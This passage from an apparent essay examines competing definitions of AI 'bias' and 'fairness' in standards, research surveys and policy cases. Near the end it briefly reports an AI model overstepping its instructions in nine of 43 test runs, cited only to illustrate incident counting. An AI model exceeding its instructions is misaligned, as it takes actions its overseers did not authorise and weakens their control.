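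Under this definition, bias is often good. A spam filter, for example, has to treat an advertisement for pills differently from a letter from one's daughter. TR 24027 calls this kind "desired bias" and contrasts it with "unwanted bias", which the system's objectives don't call for. Barr and colleagues explain that standards writers discuss injustice under "fairness" instead. By this definition of bias, the Home Office could not have bought face recognition software "without bias", because software that treats every face alike can't recognize anyone. Similarly, no vendor could sell the US government a literally unbiased language model.

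Other official bodies define bias differently. In 2022 NIST published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Special Publication 1270). It starts from another ISO definition of bias, the degree to which a value departs from the truth, and then describes three categories of bias in AI. Statistical and computational bias includes errors from unrepresentative samples. Human bias comes from mistakes in people's thinking. Systemic bias comes from an institution's practices, which can put some groups at a disadvantage even if nobody there is prejudiced. In 2023 the European Union and the United States published the first version of a joint list of terms, which describes harmful AI bias roughly as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes.

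The table applies the three definitions to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | TR 24027 | NIST | EU-US list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scale adds 3 kilograms to every parcel | Not biased, because it treats all parcels alike | Biased | Biased only if the result is unfair to someone |
| A credit program turns down people who never pay their bills | Biased, as desired | Not biased | Not biased |
| A pension fund charges women more because they live longer on average | Biased | Arguably a systemic bias | Arguably not biased, because the average is correct |

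A supplier who promised a "bias-free" product could therefore keep the promise under one official definition and break it under another.

The definitions of fairness are no easier to combine. Barr and colleagues quote ISO and IEC's definition, under which fair treatment "respects established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favoritism or unjust discrimination. The reference to norms is odd, because many American employers in 1960 followed an established norm when they refused to hire Black applicants. The exclusion of unjust discrimination would rule out these refusals, but only for someone who already knows they were unjust. NIST, by contrast, warns that systemic bias can arise when most people follow existing rules or norms.

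The two organizations also classify the causes of bias differently. TR 24027 lists "societal bias" among human cognitive biases, along with confirmation bias, while NIST makes systemic bias a separate category. Suppose a bank promotes only people with ten years of unbroken service, and this excludes many mothers. Someone who looks for the cause in the managers' thinking may send them on a course about prejudice, but looking at the bank's practices and changing the rule is more likely to help.

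Sometimes a standard adds to the confusion. According to Barr and colleagues, TR 24027 uses "model bias" for what happens when a program minimizes its average error and so fits typical people best. Hellström and colleagues had used the same term for any bias observed in a finished model. TR 24027 also uses "bias" in more than one sense. Its list of terms includes an entry from a statistics standard on a type of estimator, with a note that the estimator is sometimes "biased". This is the statistical sense of the word, which is unrelated to treating people or objects differently.

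For many terms, NIST's glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023), gives several definitions from different sources and lets readers choose among them. This makes it a good dictionary, but two companies that disagreed about what a term in their contract meant could each find a definition in it that supported their reading.

Several of these documents are changing. BSI, Britain's standards body, lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the general vocabulary, as current but under review. ISO and IEC corrected it in December 2025, and Slovenia's standards body republished the corrected text (SIST, 2026). ISO and IEC also drafted an amendment on generative AI (ISO/IEC, 2025) and began work on a second in October 2025. BSI lists the ISO/IEC report on bias as current. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion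 from its AI Risk Management Framework, which repeats the three categories of bias. The EU and the United States revised their joint list in April 2024.

None of this shows that developers use the definitions. Slovenia had to adopt ISO/IEC 22989 because the European standards bodies require their members to do so. Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026), a local edition of TR 24027, is slightly better evidence of demand because it came from a biomedical and health standards committee, which presumably had hospitals in mind. Barr and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act defines neither "bias" nor "fairness".

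An official definition is most useful when two parties agree in writing to follow it. A hospital can specify in a contract that "bias" has the meaning given in TR 24027, and then list the biases it doesn't want. Newspaper readers haven't agreed to that definition and will still take "bias" to mean something bad.

### Neutral names

Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit used the name "selection rate ratio" for its version of the impact ratio. IBM's name, "disparate impact ratio", is more likely to make a developer think that somebody has broken a law. Switching to the plainer name takes almost no work because the calculation stays the same. There is little evidence about how much the change helps. Fairlearn's popularity doesn't settle the question, since people may download it for its code rather than its vocabulary.

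Neutral names can also hide a wrong. If the bank that refused everyone of one religion reported only a selection rate ratio of zero, a customer might not realize that it had treated anyone badly. NIST's "demographic differentials" has the same weakness, which may be partly why journalists replaced it. A neutral name suits a gap that is still unexplained, but once an investigation has shown that the bank's officers were prejudiced, "discrimination" is more accurate. This is compatible with LaCroix and colleagues' advice to prefer literal descriptions, since a literal description such as "the bank refused them because of their religion" can also be an accusation.

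Another option is to keep the word "bias" but use it without implying blame. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, argue that researchers shouldn't treat bias and harm as the same thing. They imagine a program that offers flu vaccinations to older adults before younger ones. It favors people by age, but treating everyone alike would be worse for those most at risk. They think ordinary users can go on treating "bias" as a criticism, while researchers have a duty to be more careful. This division is hard to maintain when the two groups read each other. If a headline repeats a researcher's neutral report of a harmless bias, its readers will take it as an accusation.

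In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) propose asking about a language model's "positionality" instead of its "bias". The term comes from feminist philosophy and refers to the social and intellectual position from which a person speaks. Like Ferrer and colleagues, they treat bias as deviation from a standard, and they add that "biased" always means "biased relative to" something. They consider the word effective when a program decides who gets a loan, because a law or a benchmark can supply the standard, but they argue that nothing supplies one when someone asks a chatbot for a poem or a view on marriage.

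Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as building up in layers: the text it learned from, its later training, the developer's instructions, the product that contains it and the current conversation. They also distinguish the positions of the model's makers, the behavior the makers intended, and how the model behaves in practice. A developer might personally favor a higher minimum wage, intend the model to argue both sides, and release one that argues against it. "Biased" could describe any of these three facts, and the distinction makes it easier to ask about each one separately.

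Another example, borrowed from earlier research, is websites that require users to register under their real names. Measuring how often the software wrongly rejects names from different groups assumes that the company has already decided what a real name is and whether it needs to demand one. The word "position" draws attention to this policy rather than to the error rates that "bias" emphasizes.

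Few people outside the social sciences know the new term, and it could reduce the blame companies face, because having a position sounds much more respectable than being biased. If a chatbot tells users that a safe vaccine is dangerous, the main problem is that the statement is false, whatever position it reflects. Murray-Rust and colleagues also accept that a model is not an accountable speaker. A person can defend or change a position they state, but somebody at the company has to do this for a model, so the term is useful only if it leads people to ask who that is. The paper came out in November 2026, too recently to tell whether others will adopt its vocabulary.

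### Stating the meaning each time

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) asked researchers to explain what they mean by "bias" instead of proposing a new word. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found "racial bias" used for different things. In some papers, it meant that a program's internal representations placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. In others, it meant that a program gave sentences different emotional scores depending on the names in them, or that a filter rated posts in African-American English as more offensive than other posts.

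Many of the papers did not explain what was wrong with the behavior they studied. Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent moral concern in 32% of the papers, which often focused instead on how well the system performed. The papers' measurements also often did not match their concerns. Thirty papers were motivated by unfair allocation of things like jobs and credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

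Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to draw on what other fields know about language and social hierarchy, to study how the people affected use language, and to state why a behavior is harmful, in what way and to whom. The third recommendation matters most here. For the filter, an author might write: "It hides inoffensive posts by Black users more often than inoffensive posts by others, which leaves them with less say in public discussion." A reader can check the first half of that sentence against data and argue about the second, whereas "The filter is racially biased" doesn't separate the two claims.

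Later surveys suggest that many researchers have not taken the advice. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI, published in four major venues over about ten years, and reported that 82% gave no working definition of bias. They found only three that defined the word with explicit reference to Blodgett and colleagues' recommendation, although the 2020 paper already had more than 1,400 citations.

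The 82% includes papers that gave only a formula for bias, which Ghosh and Wilson did not count as a definition. Of the 155 papers without a definition, 61 gave examples of biased behavior and 94 treated bias purely mathematically, so about half of all the papers did specify something they could measure. One that Ghosh and Wilson quote defines gender bias in image search as the difference between the numbers of pictures of men and women, adjusted for scale. If one divides by the total, a search for nurses that returns eight women and two men scores 0.6. The formula makes clear what the researchers counted, but it doesn't explain why equal numbers would be right, which is what Blodgett and colleagues had asked for. The survey also mixes papers from before and after 2020, so it is poor evidence about whether the field has improved.

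Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, surveyed 20 papers on cultural bias in language models, all from 2025. Of these, 75% defined bias concretely, but only 45% gave clear moral reasons for their choices, and 60% were vague or silent about who directly uses or is affected by the system. This looks much better than Ghosh and Wilson's result, but the two surveys used different standards. Bhandari's was a small class project, and its standard for a concrete definition seems generous. The passage Bhandari quotes as a good example describes how researchers compared scores for job interviews but doesn't say what bias is.

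The study behind that passage shows why detail matters. According to Bhandari, its researchers had language models score interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. The models gave the Indian candidates lower scores because of how they spoke. Changing the names to suggest a different caste or religion made no difference by itself. An employer who heard only that the models were "biased against Indians" might remove names from the transcripts, which would not help.

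Editors and workshop organizers can ask authors to define their terms. In 2020 the organizers of a workshop on gender bias in language technology asked all authors to include a "bias statement". *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) has a good one. It defines biased language as language that creates or reinforces unfair power relations, names the harms it is concerned with, and gives the writers' nationalities and professions. A reader who finds the definition too broad at least knows what to object to. Teachers can also help by showing students how to define concepts. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (2025) describes a university course on defining and measuring concepts, and lists Blodgett and colleagues' survey as the main reading on bias.

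Sometimes adding an adjective is enough to separate two meanings of a word. British data protection law requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, while AI developers use "accuracy" for how often a system gets the right answer. In its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, the Information Commissioner's Office reserves "accuracy" for the legal duty and calls the AI measure "statistical accuracy".

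Suppose a lender's program gives a customer a 30% risk of default, and she repays in full. The prediction was not necessarily inaccurate in the legal sense, provided the lender recorded it as a prediction. If the lender's file says she is a defaulter, the record is inaccurate even if the program is right about 99% of other customers. The guidance therefore advises organizations to label such outputs as statistically informed guesses rather than facts. It also explains that a system doesn't need to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the law. Companies that read "personal data must be accurate" might otherwise worry that their systems' error rates break the law.

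This works well because the regulator controls its own guidance and "statistical accuracy" is almost self-explanatory. "Statistical bias" would have been equally useful in several of the earlier cases. But an adjective can only separate a word's senses. The lender still needs to know how many wrong predictions are acceptable, which the guidance treats as a matter of fairness. The office put the guidance under review after Parliament changed data protection law in June 2025.

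### Questions for people who disagree

Mulligan and colleagues' "fairness analytic" is a set of questions for people who may never agree on a definition of fairness. It has six main dimensions, divided into about 18 narrower ones. Mulligan and colleagues mention child protection as another field where it could help. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a program to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The program gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years.

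The table takes one question from each dimension. The answers are invented, but people have taken similar positions.

| Dimension | Question | An official's answer | A parent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | What is fairness for? | Giving every child the same protection | Treating every family with respect |
| Relationship to society | What is the system that should be fair? | The score | The score, the staff and the hotline that anyone can call |
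| Unfairness | What violates fairness? | Missing a child in danger | Investigating people for being poor |
| Protection | Which groups should one compare? | Black and white children | Families that use public services and families that pay for private ones |
| Provision | Who has to behave fairly? | The program's designers | The county |
| Context | When should one measure it? | When staff decide whether to investigate | A year later, when it is clear who did nothing wrong |

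The official and the parent could both say they want the program to be fair, and each might think the other obstinate. The table shows that they disagree about several separate things, some of which research can clarify. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared what staff decided with what would have happened if they had followed the score alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9 percentage points with the staff's decisions, and would have been 20 with the score alone. By this measure, someone who judged the whole system by the score would have overestimated its disparity.

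Whether the smaller gap was fairer depends on the third row. If staff had dismissed many accurate warnings about Black children, the official could object that the staff had made the numbers more equal by protecting those children less. The analytic doesn't determine who is right, but it makes it harder for either side to change the question halfway through, for example from what the score does to what the county does.

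Working through the questions takes time, and there is little evidence that it works. Mulligan and colleagues tried it on the COMPAS dispute, after everyone had stated their positions. They expected it to be more useful at the start of a project, and one of them hoped to use it in trials of risk scores in 16 California counties, a first step towards a new bail law that voters rejected in November 2020. A good test would give the same design problem to several teams, let half of them use the questions, and see whether those teams discovered their disagreements earlier.

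The official and the parent might also disagree about what the score measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, points out that many things a program is supposed to predict or protect, such as risk, ability or fairness itself, can't be observed directly. Researchers have to infer them from something they can observe, and choosing what to observe involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach borrow the social sciences' tests of construct validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it stands for.

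Several of these tests apply to Allegheny County's score. Removal from home doesn't fully match what people mean by danger to a child, because it leaves out children whom nobody reported and includes some whom the authorities removed by mistake. The score does agree with another sign of danger, since a later study found that children with high scores had gone to hospital with injuries more often than those with low scores. But critics suspected that the score partly measured poverty, because the program used records of public services, which poor families need more often. Using the score could also change what the records mean, because some parents may stop asking for help if they learn that asking can raise their score.

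A measurement can pass some of these tests and fail others, so testing usually gives reasons for or against a measurement rather than proof that it is valid. Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as an essentially contested concept, in Gallie's sense, and hold that many disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes over what fairness is. Testing can show that a formula fails to capture what one side means by fairness, but not that this side means the right thing. Testing is still an improvement on how developers used the four-fifths rule, because anyone who had asked what the ratio stood for would have noticed that it left out the employer's reasons.

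The main objection is the time required. A small company that wants to screen job applicants can calculate an impact ratio in an afternoon, while a thorough study of whether its score measures ability could take months. This is a good reason to require less study of a program that sorts office supplies than of one that can lead to a family losing a child.

### Whether wording changes judgments

All these proposals assume that words affect what people think of a system, but experiments only partly support this. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, ran two studies in which people read about automated decision systems under different names, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". In the first, 397 people rated the properties they expected such systems to have, and the name affected their ratings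 of properties such as complexity. In the second, 622 people judged systems in practical settings, and the name affected some of their judgments, including how much they trusted the system.

The choice of term matters for research as well as for advertising. If one team finds that people distrust an "algorithm" that assigns work shifts, and another finds that they trust a "computer program" that does the same, the results may differ only because of the wording. Langer and colleagues also point out that a company could choose its terms to get the reaction it wants.

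Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) later tested the advice to describe systems literally. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, they showed 954 people descriptions of invented products. Some people read descriptions that made the products sound like thinking or communicating beings, and others read plainer ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust products described in humanlike terms. The kind of product seemed to matter more, and people often explained their choices by how much was at stake if the product went wrong.

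The two results are compatible, since one concerns a system's name and the other the verbs and metaphors around it. Together they suggest that changing a word can matter, but that one can't assume it will. Plain descriptions may also be worth having even if they don't change trust, because they can still help readers understand a product better. To test this, an experimenter would have to ask people what they think the product does.

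The two experiments didn't test moral words, so they don't show how people understand "biased", "fair" or "safe". Such words may have a larger effect because they already contain a judgment. New York's law would make a good test. An experimenter could show people the same table of impact ratios, headed "bias audit" for half of them and "selection rates by group" for the rest, and ask them all whether the employer had passed. If the two groups gave the same answers, the city could keep the name "bias audit".

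### The case for leaving words vague

Some people, however, think that vague language can be useful. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of an early twentieth-century zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum relied on professional scientists, amateur naturalists, trappers and university administrators. Its director wanted evidence for theories about evolution and the environment, many amateurs wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They never agreed on what the museum was for, yet together they built an important collection.

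Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that several groups can use for their own purposes but still recognize as the same thing, such as a specimen or a map of California. A word can work in a similar way. Murray-Rust and colleagues want to replace "bias" for language models, but they accept that it can be a useful boundary object when people discuss the harms of automated decisions. An engineer can test for bias and a lawyer can sue over it, and they might never meet if they had to agree on a definition first.

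Insisting on precision too early can also favor whoever writes the definition. In a meeting about child protection, the people who brought the software will usually be the ones with a formula for fairness. If the group adopts that formula at the start, parents whose complaints don't fit it may be treated as off topic. Mulligan and colleagues similarly warn that one discipline's definition can come to seem the natural one. They designed their questions to keep the disagreement visible instead of settling it.

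But the museum's director gave collectors exact instructions for preserving animals and recording where and when they had caught them. Trappers didn't need to know any theory of evolution, but a specimen without a label was nearly useless to the scientists. Similarly, a city council can hold a meeting on "bias" without defining the word. If it then buys software, the contract needs to state which error rates the supplier must measure, for which groups, and how large a difference between groups the council will accept.

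In some kinds of work, people have to agree on terms before they can cooperate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It calls for "harmonized terminology" so that people in the field can communicate effectively, and for AI laboratories, companies and governments to share reports of security incidents, which is difficult if they count incidents differently. When Claude Mythos 5 overstepped its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a British test, Anthropic wrote about a single incident. Another company might have reported nine, and a government that compared the totals would have concluded that that company's models were more dangerous.

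"AI security" has at least two meanings in the agenda. It covers protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, and also protecting computers from attacks by AI agents. Measures that provide one kind of protection do not necessarily provide the other, so a government that funded "AI security" might get only one while believing it had paid for both.

The agenda's list of the ten most important priorities begins with a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI and includes tamper-proof hardware for storing models, but it leaves out common terminology. That seems right, since a shared glossary doesn't prevent theft. But the second item, better sharing of information about incidents, will require people to agree on what counts as an incident.
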